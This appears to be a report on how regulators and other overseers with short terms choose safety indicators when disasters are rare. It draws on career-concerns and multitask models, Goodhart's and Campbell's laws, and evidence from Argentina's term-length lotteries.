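# How overseers with short tenures choose indicators when safety outcomes are hard to observe

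## Why safety is hard to observe within one term of office

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check how someone else conducts an activity. Nuclear regulators oversee reactor operators, company directors oversee managers, and a small set of officials and directors oversee the companies that build advanced AI models. Overseers usually serve for a few years at a time. Measures that make a dangerous activity safer often take longer than that to show results, and those results are accidents that did not happen, which nobody can count. So an overseer who wants to know whether safety is improving, or a minister who wants to know whether the overseer is doing a good job, looks at indicators such as inspections completed, injuries reported, fines collected and tests passed.

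The suspicion is that short terms make this worse. An overseer who will be gone in four years has a reason to prefer measures that improve within four years, whether or not they track the risk that matters. Spelled out, the argument has three links:

1. A short term shortens the overseer's horizon, meaning how far ahead the overseer gives weight to results when deciding.
2. A short horizon leads the overseer to favour indicators that are easy to see and quick to move.
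3. Reliance on those indicators leaves the activity less safe than it would otherwise have been.

Short tenures, short-term thinking and poor indicators do not always occur together. A regulator with two years in post may care a great deal about events twenty years away, out of conscience or professional pride. An overseer who thinks twenty years ahead may still watch this year's inspection count because nothing better is available. And a measure that is quick and easy to observe may also be a good one.

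Most research addresses one link at a time, and it is easy to read too much into it. Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013), for example, argue that measuring people's output and paying them by it produces bad results under certain conditions, and that the damage is greater in public service than in private firms. Their argument supports the third link, but it gives no reason to think that officials with short terms choose such measures more often than anyone else does.

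### Term, tenure and horizon

An overseer's tenure, the time actually served, can differ from the term, the period of formal appointment. A commissioner may leave eighteen months into a five-year term to take a job in industry, or win reappointment twice and stay for fifteen years. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulatory agencies, lists fixed terms for board members, multi-member boards and rules that allow removal only for "good cause" among the formal devices that are supposed to keep a regulator independent of politicians. It warns that formal independence can differ from actual independence, and points to work on central banks in developing countries that looked at how often the banks' heads changed. Comparing officials by the length of their statutory terms may therefore miss differences in how long they actually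 serve.

An official's planning horizon can differ from her expected tenure, and it depends a good deal on whether her term is renewable. Suppose one regulator has a renewable four-year term and, going by her predecessors, can expect to serve for twelve years, while another has a single seven-year term. The first may well plan only four years at a time, despite her longer expected tenure, because she keeps her job only if her appointer likes what is visible by the end of year four. The second doesn't need to impress anyone until he starts looking for his next post. An official whom a president can dismiss at any time is under constant pressure of the kind the first regulator faces at reappointment. Gailmard (2023), in a thesis on political appointees and elected representatives, argues that the mere possibility of removal gives officials a reason to demonstrate skill, and that this can distort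 the policies they choose. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the general incentive to act so that future employers or appointers will think well of one's ability.

Long, well-protected terms also have drawbacks. Carrigan and Poole mention weaker accountability to politicians and the public, less transparent decisions, and a greater risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

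The people above the overseer also have short time horizons. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson imagines the new head of a motor vehicle registry who wants money to shorten the queues. The legislature would face a real and immediate cost in return for only "dubious and postponed benefits", since no individual legislator gains much from a shorter queue. Queues are at least easy to see, so a regulator who asks for money to prevent an explosion that might otherwise happen in 2050 has a harder case to make.

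### Kinds of indicator

*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* strictly defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for something people cannot measure directly. People also use the word loosely for any data on social conditions. Overseers rely on both kinds. They count explosions to measure the harm itself, and they count inspections as a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly or in time.

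Suppose a regulator wants to prevent explosions at a plant that stores flammable gas under pressure. The plant depends on relief valves, which open when the pressure rises too high. A valve that has rusted shut makes no difference while the pressure stays normal.

| Kind of indicator | What it measures | At the gas plant | When the regulator can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Resources for the work | Inspectors hired, money for valve tests | At once |
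| Activity | The work itself | Valve inspections carried out | Within weeks |
| Output | What the work directly produces | Faulty valves replaced | Within months |
| Outcome | The change that was the point | Fewer explosions | Perhaps not for decades |

Measures further down the table are closer to the goal but take longer to become available. Every step also rests on an assumption. More inspectors lead to more inspections only if they visit sites, and more inspections lead to safer valves only if the inspectors can recognize a bad valve.

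A second, independent distinction is between leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators track conditions that people think precede harm, such as the share of valves overdue for a test. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as explosions. The label depends on the harm in question. A small gas leak is a lagging indicator of leaks and may be a leading indicator of explosions. Lagging indicators can be quick to collect, as when a plant manager learns of a broken wrist the same afternoon. A leading indicator is only as good as the belief connecting it to the harm, and few people get to test that belief when the harm is very rare.

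### Wilson's four types of agency

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs and outcomes. He used "outputs" to mean the work that staff do from day to day (closer to "activity" in the table above) and "outcomes" to mean the difference that the work makes.

| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
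|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency | Procedural agency |
| **Managers cannot observe the work** | Craft agency | Coping agency |

An office that pays pensions is a production agency, because a manager can watch the clerks work and check that the right people got the right money. A peacetime army is a procedural agency, because its officers can watch every drill but cannot know whether it would win a war. Detective work is a craft, because superiors cannot watch detectives work but can see whether they solved the case. Police patrol is closer to a coping agency, where managers can observe neither the work nor its results.

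Disaster prevention fits the procedural type best. The head of a safety agency can count inspections, licences and enforcement orders, but not the disasters they averted. Where headquarters cannot tell a careful inspection from a hurried one, the agency moves closer to the coping type. Outcomes are easier to observe in other kinds of protective regulation. *Measuring organization (2013)* could use air quality outcomes to compare three ways of classifying US state environmental agencies, including Wilson's, because air quality is measured every day.

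Even when overseers can see an outcome, they may not be able to tell who deserves the credit. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tried to measure Wilson's scheme of four agency types for the first time. They coded more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies had stated in performance reports between 2000 and 2012. To judge observability, they asked whether the agency's own programmes could account for meeting each objective or whether this depended on outside actors and conditions. Politicisation was associated with lower performance in craft and production agencies, as Wilson had expected. Vacancies in appointed posts were associated with lower performance only in agencies that fitted none of the four types, so the study does not straightforwardly support the idea that interrupted leadership hurts procedural agencies in particular. Disaster prevention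 does badly on this demanding test of observability, because it is much harder to tell whether a regulator helped prevent a reactor meltdown than to see that none occurred.

### What four clean years show

Suppose a plant has a constant yearly risk of disaster of either 1% or 2%, and each year is independent of the others. The overseer serves for four years and does not know which figure is right.

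| | Yearly risk 1% | Yearly risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of four clean years | 0.99⁴ = 96.1% | 0.98⁴ = 92.2% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in four years | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in forty years | 33.1% | 55.4% |

Suppose an overseer starts out thinking that a 1% and a 2% annual chance of disaster are equally likely, and four years pass without a disaster. The chance of four such years is 0.961 at the lower rate and 0.922 at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 0.50 to 0.961 / (0.961 + 0.922), or about 0.51. The overseer has learned almost nothing about which rate is correct from a full term of watching for disasters.

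Judging overseers by this record mostly means judging their luck. About 92 of every hundred overseers at the more dangerous plant finish their term without a disaster, while about four of every hundred at the safer plant have one. A disaster is much better evidence than a quiet term, but knowing only that one occurred within the four years moves even odds to just 66 to 34, approximately, in favour of the higher rate. Politicians tend to react more strongly than that. Carrigan notes in *Structured to Fail* that policymakers overhauled the regulatory machinery after the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan. They may have been right to, since an inquiry can uncover far more than the fact that an accident occurred, although it comes after the harm.

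Ruling out a yearly accident risk of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 298 years without an accident. A plant with that risk has a 0.99ⁿ chance of going n years without one, and this chance falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a statistical shortcut to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or no complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, provided n is above 30. Setting 3/n to 1% gives 300 years, which for one plant is 75 consecutive four-year terms. Four years is too short for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 53% a year, so one term without an accident does not rule out even a 50% yearly risk.

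A regulator with a hundred similar plants collects three hundred plant-years of evidence in three years. Over a four-year term, it would expect about four disasters at the lower rate and eight at the higher, a difference an overseer might notice. With five plants, collecting the same evidence takes sixty years. Pooling data across plants also assumes that the plants are alike and that the risk stays constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that its makers keep rebuilding, as the developers of the most capable AI models do.

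When harm is less obvious than an explosion, a record of zero may only mean that nobody checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

The same table shows why the horizon might matter. An overseer who cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1% on the first day lowers the chance of a disaster during the term by about 4 percentage points. Over forty years the reduction is about 22 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes after the overseer has left office, but the overseer has to argue with the plant's owners over the cost during the term.

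Longer terms would do little to make the outcome itself more informative. Eight clean years move even odds to 52 to 48, and twenty clean years move them to 55 to 45. A patient overseer of a single plant therefore learns almost as little from outcomes as an impatient one, and both have to use proxies. A short term could still affect which proxies an overseer chooses.

### What happens to a proxy in use

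The choice of indicator is unlikely to be purely technical. Baldwin (2016) argues that regulators set priorities partly according to how they think about risk and what resources they have, and partly to maintain their reputation with political overseers and the public. An indicator that helps maintain that reputation also attracts pressure, and two well-known observations from the 1970s describe the effects of such pressure.

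In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down, as the economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The turbulence of the mid-1970s, which included an oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust, could explain some of this. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he offered a half-joking law that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006).

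Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, drew on the evaluation of social programmes to argue that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. He called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but his examples are good. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by failing to record complaints, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

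Campbell's law covers gaming, in which people improve an indicator without improving the goal behind it. Goodhart's law is broader because it also covers cases where the link between indicator and goal fails without anyone cheating. At the gas plant, an agency that rates its inspectors by the number of valves they inspect may get falsified forms, or honest inspectors who stick to the valves that are easy to reach. Economists call the second case the multitask problem, in which a reward for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

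Campbell gave a contrasting example from Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. An overseer who starts to reward people for a reliable safety indicator removes the protection it had when little depended on it. The damage may take a few years to show, and an overseer with a short term may have left by then.

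## What formal models predict about short terms and visible results

An overseer's career depends on what other people conclude from results they only partly understand. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, mostly for managers and politicians, but they have rarely varied the length of a term. Their models mainly address the link between a short horizon and a preference for visible indicators. They show that this preference would make sense under certain assumptions, but not that real overseers have it.

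### Reputation and noisy results

Bengt Holmström gave the standard account of career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a paper that economists already knew in a version from 1982. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, reduced it to two periods. An official's result today is

x = θ + e

where θ is her ability and e is her effort. Nobody knows θ, including the official herself. Evaluators see x but not e, and tomorrow they pay her according to the ability they infer. They can work out how hard a sensible person in her post would try, so they subtract that amount from the result and take the rest to be ability.

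Evaluators judge the overseer's ability by subtracting the effort they expect of her from her results, so working hard doesn't fool them. But if she slacked, they would still subtract the expected effort and think her less able than she is. She therefore works up to the point where the marginal disutility of effort equals δ, the weight she gives to the next period relative to the current one.

Most results also depend on luck, so let x = θ + e + ε, where ε is noise that averages zero. Evaluators now move only part of the way from their earlier opinion towards the new result. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution, the fraction is

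b = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

and the official works until the cost of extra effort equals δ × b. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2006), in *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits*, use the same weight for voters who judge state governors. If luck and ability vary equally, b is 0.5. If luck varies nine times as much, b is 0.1 and the same effort earns a fifth of the reputation, so an official with two kinds of work has a reason to favour the one with the less noisy results. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics but found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

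Accident records score very low on this measure. Suppose half of all overseers are competent and hold the plant's yearly disaster risk at 1%, while the rest leave it at 2%. Competence then explains about 0.7% of the variance in whether a disaster happens during a four-year term, so b is about 0.007. (This is rough, because a yes-or-no outcome can't follow a normal distribution.) Twenty years in office would raise b only to about 0.03. An overseer who could improve either her accident record or an inspection count with b = 0.5 would help her career much more by improving the inspection count.

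Tirole concludes from the model that career concerns motivate an official only if four conditions hold. The people who decide her future must be able to see how she did, and her results must indicate how she would do in later jobs. She must also care enough about the future, and showing her ability must not be too burdensome. A short term hides some of her results, because people reviewing her in year four cannot see benefits that will only appear in year nine.

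When luck and ability have equal variances, evaluators give an official's first yearly result a weight of 1/2, her second 1/3 and her tenth 1/11, because by then they have largely made up their minds about her. Frequent turnover therefore fills posts with people whose reputations still depend heavily on each new result. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, career motives help or harm the employer depending on how closely the returns to a person's reputation match the employer's own returns. For example, an overseer who increases inspections to impress evaluators does some good if the inspections find faults.

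### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled the multitask problem mathematically. One of their examples is a building contractor who divides his time between finishing by the agreed date, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. Up to a point he doesn't mind working, so he will put in some hours for a flat fee. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he ignores detail entirely.

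Under these assumptions, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality worth more to him than an hour on detail, so he spends all his hours on punctuality. With a flat fee, he doesn't care how he divides his time, so he can do what the homeowner asks.

The result is less extreme when the tasks compete less directly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate on the measurable task is

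bonus = B₁ − B₂ × k

where B₁ is the value of a little more measurable work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasurable work, and k is the amount of unmeasurable work that one extra unit of measurable work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of routine inspection is worth 1, an extra hour of hazard analysis is worth 3, and each hour of inspection displaces half an hour of analysis. The best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. In principle the agency should penalise inspections. If inspectors could dodge the penalty by leaving visits unrecorded, it should just offer no bonus. This holds even if the inspection count is perfectly accurate, so an agency needs a better reason than accuracy for rewarding people by an indicator.

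In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies the argument to safety. He thinks the Gulf of Mexico oil spill probably happened partly because BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slightly late repair to a backup system seems to carry almost no risk.

Regulators seldom get bonuses for inspections, and Tirole argues that governments are right to keep such incentives weak. But concern for reputation can do the same damage as a bonus, and it is harder to remove because a minister can't stop a regulator's future employers from being impressed by a shrinking inspection backlog. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An agency could give hazard research to people who have no inspection targets, although the head of the agency would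 still be responsible for both research and inspections.

### Agencies with several missions

Many regulators have to approve licences promptly as well as prevent disasters. Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont studied such officials by changing one assumption of the career-concerns model. In their version, an official's result is ability multiplied by effort (x = θe), so it reveals ability only if the official tried.

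If a regulator puts no effort into checking old plants for newly discovered hazards, her results will be poor however talented she is. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ignore those results, which leaves her no reason to try. The model also allows an outcome in which she tries and evaluators pay attention, but nothing in it ensures that outcome. Tirole's own example is a Department of Justice lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible. Checking whether his choice of cases made economic sense would reveal little about his talent, so he has little reason to consider economic sense when choosing them.

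An official might also split her effort evenly between two missions. In the version Tirole works through, if she has even a slight private preference for one mission, she moves all her effort to it, and evaluators no longer have grounds for giving the two results equal weight. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that multiple missions weaken them, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing.

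None of this requires a short term, since even a regulator appointed for life could neglect hazard reviews if nobody whose opinion she valued looked at them. Professional norms might matter more than tenure. Tirole suggests that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. By the same reasoning, safety engineers might attend to hazards that no minister asks about.

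### A worked illustration of delay

To say anything about the length of a term, the models need an assumption about when results appear. The following numbers are purely illustrative.

In a simple model, an overseer cares only about the credit she receives while in office. She can do visible work, whose results everyone sees at once, or slow work, whose results are worth three times as much but appear after a random delay averaging eight years. If the results haven't appeared yet, the chance that they appear in the coming year is constant. Slow work done on the first day of a T-year term therefore has a 1 − e^(−T/8) chance of showing results before the term ends.

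| Term | Chance that slow work from the first day shows in time | Expected credit for it (visible work = 1) | Share of the term she spends on slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 0.66 | None |
| 4 years | 39% | 1.18 | 19% |
| 7 years | 58% | 1.75 | 54% |
| 12 years | 78% | 2.33 | 73% |

Slow work earns more credit than visible work when 3 × (1 − e^(−T/8)) is greater than 1, so T must be above 8 × ln 1.5, or about 3.2 years. An overseer with a shorter term does no slow work. An overseer with a longer term starts with slow work and switches to visible work when she has 3.2 years left, which gives the last column of the table. Two successive four-year overseers spend 19% of their eight years on slow work, while one overseer with an eight-year term spends 59%. If an overseer wants reappointment, T is the time until that decision.

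The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It is D × ln(R / (R − 1)), where D is the average delay in years and slow work is worth R times as much as visible work. If slow work is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to about ten months. If the average delay is fifty years, which is closer to the case of a rare disaster, it rises to about twenty years. Overseers with two-year and seven-year terms then behave identically, because neither does any slow work. Longer terms should therefore help most with work that takes perhaps five or ten years to show results, such as replacing ageing equipment or training inspectors. They would do much less to prevent very rare events, where people usually worry most about short terms.

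### Credit after leaving office

The illustration makes the harsh assumption that the overseer gets no credit for results that appear after she leaves. If she gets 20% of that credit, the threshold falls from 3.2 years to about 1.5. If she gets a third or more, she prefers slow work however short her term is.

Caring about the outcome itself has a similar effect. If each unit of real benefit, whenever it arrives, matters to an overseer half as much as a unit of personal credit, she chooses slow work whatever the length of her term. The argument against short terms therefore holds only if overseers care a lot about their careers and little about what happens after they leave.

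Economists differ in how much weight they give to such motives. In *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, Maskin (2010) puts the desire to leave a legacy first among the things that might lead a representative to serve the public, but adds that it may not always be enough. Shchetinin cites evidence that some bureaucrats care about the results of their work, and studies how this combines with career concerns.

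Employers can also tie pay to information that arrives later. Holmström argues that they should do so when that information is valuable, and that letting executives sell their stock options quickly in the 1990s was unsound. It is hard to see an equivalent for the head of a safety agency. A government could in principle hold back part of her pension until it knew how her decisions had turned out, but by then several successors would also have a claim to the credit or a share of the blame.

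### The case for short terms and frequent review

Alt and colleagues model a governor whose ability nobody knows, and voters who see the public goods she provides but can't tell ability from effort or luck. If the law limits her to one term, she makes the minimum effort because she can't be re-elected. If she can serve two, she tries at least as hard in her first term, and harder if the office is valuable enough to her. In her second term she again makes the minimum effort, but by then voters have had a chance to remove the weaker governors. The model leaves out any hope of higher office or a place in history.

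They compare renewable with non-renewable terms and don't directly address how long a term should be. Still, a reviewer who evaluates an overseer every two years has more chances to dismiss a bad one than a reviewer who does so every seven. How useful those chances are depends on what the reviewer can see. If he judges overseers by inspection counts, he will keep the ones who produce high counts, which helps safety only if they are also good at preventing explosions.

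Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), argue that re-election disciplines officials and lets the public screen them, but may also lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. They ask when the public should decide for itself, when it should leave decisions to officials who face re-election ("politicians"), and when it should leave them to officials who don't ("judges"). People who might die in an accident thirty years from now are in a somewhat similar position to these minorities, because they have little say in whether today's overseer keeps her job.

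*Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies* (Guerriero 2008) models regulators and judges who work to uncover evidence about an electricity company's true costs. Elected officials want to impress voters, while appointed ones want to impress their professional peers. Under fairly mild assumptions, the elected officials try harder, which leads to lower prices. The comparison becomes uncertain once society also cares about the company's investment. Voters can easily see low prices this year, but they may not notice too little investment in power stations for a long time.

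The risk of capture is a further argument for short terms, and Tirole makes a related one about how long a government should be able to bind itself. Suppose a firm supplies the government over two periods and could invest in cutting its costs. If the government commits to a price for both periods, the firm keeps the savings, so it has a reason to invest. If each administration sets its own price, the firm expects the next one to take the savings, so it doesn't invest. But an administration that secretly favours the firm could use a long commitment to lock in a high price. Short commitments allow a more honest successor to undo the damage.

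Results about the length of contracts don't carry over directly to the length of officials' terms, and theory alone doesn't settle whether short terms reduce capture. A firm that spends years winning over an overseer loses the benefit when she leaves, so a short term makes her a less attractive target. But an overseer who will need a new job in two years may hope to find it in the industry. In Guerriero's model, this motive weakens the extra effort that elections would otherwise produce.

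Capture may be an especially serious problem in safety regulation. Tirole argues that interest groups have more influence over an official when they gain from her withholding information. The owner of a corroded pipeline would gain if an inspector did not report the corrosion, whereas environmentalists have no reason to want an agency to hide the fact that a pollution-control project is cheap.

Fear of capture is also a rival explanation for why agencies rely on visible indicators. Legislators who don't trust officials' judgement can bind them to rules about things anyone can check. Tirole points out that government purchasing rules often put price ahead of quality because a corrupt officer can skew a quality assessment to favour a friend. An agency might count inspections for the same reason, in which case longer terms would not change its indicators.

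### What evaluators can see

Showing evaluators more of an overseer's work can backfire if they see her decisions but not the consequences. Suppose 30% of proposed plant designs are dangerous. Half of reviewers always judge correctly, the other half's judgments are equivalent to a coin toss, and no reviewer knows which kind she is. A reviewer who concludes that a design is dangerous will be right 56% of the time.

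Suppose evaluators see only a reviewer's verdict and assume it is honest. Able reviewers find danger in 30% of designs and weak ones in 50%, so a verdict of "dangerous" lowers their estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to about 38%, while "safe" raises it to 58%. Calling the design safe is therefore best for her reputation, whatever she thinks of it. If evaluators instead wait until they know whether the design was dangerous, a reviewer who thinks it is dangerous does better by saying so, with an expected reputation of 38%, against 29% for calling it safe.

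A short term makes the bad version more likely, because evaluators have to judge an overseer before anyone knows the consequences of her decisions. A longer term helps only if those consequences eventually appear, and they often don't. For example, if a firm drops a plant design after a reviewer calls it dangerous, nobody finds out whether the plant would have exploded.

In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole model an official who spends money on particular groups to show that she shares their concerns. If voters already know how inclined she is to spend, or can't see how the spending affects the deficit, the deficit grows larger than it would under an official who never faces re-election. If they don't know her inclination and can see the deficit, she may become more careful with money. A plant's margin of safety resembles a deficit that voters can't see, because an overseer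 who wants to be known for quick approvals can reduce it without anyone noticing. Publishing a good measure of the margin might stop her, even if her term stayed the same.

More precise measurement doesn't always improve incentives. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) derives conditions under which it does. A key condition concerns how an official's effort changes what her results reveal about her ability.

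An overseer may prefer to avoid decisions that would reveal a lot about her judgement. If she is already likely to be reappointed, she could lose her job by closing a plant that most people think is safe, and she would gain little by being right. An overseer who expects to lose her post has less to fear and may even want to gamble. Security of tenure removes the fear of dismissal, but it also protects incompetent overseers. *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions* is about this kind of problem and covers dismissal, tenure and term limits.

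### Predictions that data could refute

- Overseers shift towards quick, visible work as a reappointment decision or a departure approaches. If the mix of work stays the same throughout the term, the delay model is wrong or the overseers care about more than credit in office.
- Longer terms make the most difference to work that takes about five to ten years to show results, and little difference to the prevention of very rare disasters.
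- Among overseers with equally long terms, those who can win reappointment favour visible indicators more than those who can't, unless the others are trying to impress a future employer.
- Overseers do more slow work when an agency finds a good way to make its results visible, even if terms stay the same.
- If long service leads to capture, overseers become more lenient towards the same firms over time, and newly arrived successors are stricter.
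- If distrust of officials explains the use of visible indicators, agencies use them most where legislators allow the least discretion, whatever the length of the term.

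## Comparisons of officials with longer and shorter terms

Comparing officials who have long terms with officials who have short ones can mislead, because governments choose term lengths for a reason. For example, a state may shorten its regulators' terms because it suspects them of corruption. If those regulators then perform badly, the cause could be the short terms or the corruption. The best evidence comes from legislatures that drew lots to decide which members would serve longer. The draw doesn't depend on members' talent or diligence, so a later difference between the groups most likely comes from term length.

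Legislators don't oversee reactors or pipelines, and the studies below measured effort, decisions, prices and budgets rather than safety. These studies are mostly evidence on whether officials with short terms also have short horizons.

### Two lotteries in the Argentine Congress

Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983 and elected all 254 members of its Chamber of Deputies at once. Deputies normally serve four years, with half the seats up for election every two years, so half of the first deputies could serve only two years. Each party's delegation from each province split its members into two groups as evenly as it could. In January 1984, a public draw assigned four-year terms to one group and two-year terms to the other.

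*Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) compared the groups over the following two years, while both sat in the same chamber. Eight deputies had died or resigned, leaving 246.

| Measure of effort | Four-year deputies compared with two-year deputies |
|---|---|
| Attendance at floor sessions | 3% higher |
| Attendance at committees | 12% higher |
| Committee bills signed | 14% to 19% more |
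| Speeches on the floor | 13% to 30% more, but could be chance |
| Bills introduced | 14% to 20% more, but could be chance |
| Own bills that became law | About twice as many |

(Where the table gives a range, the two figures come from estimates with and without adjustments for things like age, profession and party position.)

In 2001 Argentina renewed its whole Senate, and the 71 new senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years. Dal Bó and Rossi had only three measures for this episode, covering 65 senators over two years. Senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those with two-year terms. They also attended slightly more often and got 27% more bills passed, but with so few senators these two differences could easily be due to chance.

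In the published version, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Dal Bó and Rossi also combined the measures into a single index. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, that longer terms raised effort by 0.21 standard deviations for deputies and 0.46 for senators. If effort follows a bell curve, that would move a typical deputy from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a typical senator to about the 68th.

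All of these measure activity or output, and some are easy to inflate. Domingo Purita, a Peronist deputy, introduced 123 bills, while Jesús Rodríguez, of the Radical party, introduced one. Each had one bill pass, but judging them by the number of bills they introduced would make Purita seem by far the better legislator.

The results fit one prediction of the delay model quite well. The largest difference between deputies with shorter and longer terms was in bills that became law, which took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval. Attendance, which anyone can check the same day, barely differed. But two-year deputies already attended about 80% of floor sessions, so attendance had little room to rise, and the Senate results don't show the same pattern.

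The results fit less well with the idea that short terms push people towards quick, visible work. Deputies with two-year terms appear to have made fewer speeches and introduced fewer bills than their colleagues, when this idea would predict more of both, though the estimates are uncertain. Deputies with short terms seem to have done less of everything.

### Payback or campaigning

Campaigning does not clearly explain why the two-year deputies did less work. If it did, the gap should have widened in their second year and been larger for deputies from remote provinces, who had further to travel to meet voters. Dal Bó and Rossi found no clear pattern of either kind. The gap in committee work did widen in the second year, but it was no larger for deputies from remote provinces. Legislators said in interviews that Argentine parties campaign as teams, so deputies who aren't up for election often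 campaign alongside those who are, which may explain these results.

The Senate was a cleaner test because neither the four-year nor the six-year senators had begun campaigning two years into their terms. By then, the six-year senators had introduced 81% more bills than the four-year senators and got 64% more passed.

Dal Bó and Rossi favor the explanation that deputies put in more effort when they have longer to benefit from it. A deputy who expects to stay in Congress for long has more reason to buy a flat nearby, close her law practice, or spend months mastering a border dispute that Congress will debate for years. Only a quarter of the deputies in the study won re-election, so most of those with two-year terms served only two years.

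If deputies with longer terms worked harder because they had more time to benefit from their effort, the term they drew should have mattered less to those who were fairly sure of re-election. Dal Bó and Rossi counted a deputy as safe if she had entered Congress in the top half of her party's provincial list. Among safe deputies, the effect of a longer term on floor attendance, committee attendance and bills passed was much smaller, and in some cases disappeared. This is the most direct evidence here that how long deputies expect to serve matters, as opposed to the formal term.

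Demoralisation from losing the lottery doesn't seem to explain the gap. Disappointment should fade, so the gap should have been widest in the first few months, and monthly records didn't show that. The later benefits of effort also don't seem to come only from learning the job once, because experienced senators responded to longer terms about as much as new ones did.

An alternative explanation that is harder to rule out is that the chamber had an informal understanding that members far from an election do more of the work. In that case, if the total amount of work is fixed, giving everyone a longer term would produce no extra work. The legislators whom Dal Bó and Rossi interviewed thought such an understanding very unlikely in Argentina.

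Arkansas and Texas have also assigned state senators' term lengths by lottery. Rocío Titiunik studied these senators' abstentions and the bills they introduced, in work later published as *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (2016). Dal Bó and Rossi report that her results point in the same direction as theirs. This matters because their own evidence comes from one country's Congress just after a dictatorship, which is an unusual setting.

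The lotteries suggest that politicians work harder when their terms are longer, at least for terms of between two and six years. Classic theories of elections predict the opposite, since politicians who face the voters more often should work harder. The lotteries can't show whether a twelve-year term would be better still, or whether the extra bills benefited anyone.

### How a short term could make a regulator lenient

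American public utility commissions, the state boards that decide, among other things, what electricity companies may charge, are closer to the kind of overseer this report considers. Leaver (2001) noted in *Squawk and Capture* that all but one of the 34 states that appointed their commissioners gave them terms of six years or less. Ten of the 34 had shorter terms in 1997 than in 1962, and none had longer ones. The usual justification for short terms is that they make it harder for companies to capture their regulators.

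Leaver thought short terms might instead encourage what the economist George Hilton had in 1972 called "minimal squawk" behaviour. In Hilton's account, commissioners kept companies quiet because they hoped to work for them later. By the time Leaver wrote, legislation had largely stopped commissioners from taking such jobs, so in her account they worry about their reputation with professional peers and other employers.

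*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) models a commissioner regulating a company whose costs are equally likely to be low or high. If costs are low, she should be tough and order a review that will cut prices. If they are high, she should be generous and leave prices alone. Her evidence about costs is imperfect, and able commissioners read it better than weak ones. She knows whether she is able or weak, but her evaluators don't. Only the company knows its true costs, and it announces in advance that it will publicise her mistakes if she is tough and keep quiet if she is generous.

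Suppose able commissioners judge costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that there are equally many of each. If evaluators assume that every commissioner follows her own evidence, they reach these conclusions:

| What the evaluators learn | Chance they give that she is able |
|---|---|
| She ordered a review and was right | 60% |
| She ordered a review and was wrong | 20% |
| She did nothing | 50% |

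A weak commissioner with evidence that costs are low expects a reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% if she orders a review, compared with the 50% she keeps if she does nothing. An able commissioner with the same evidence expects 56% from ordering the review, so she prefers to order it.

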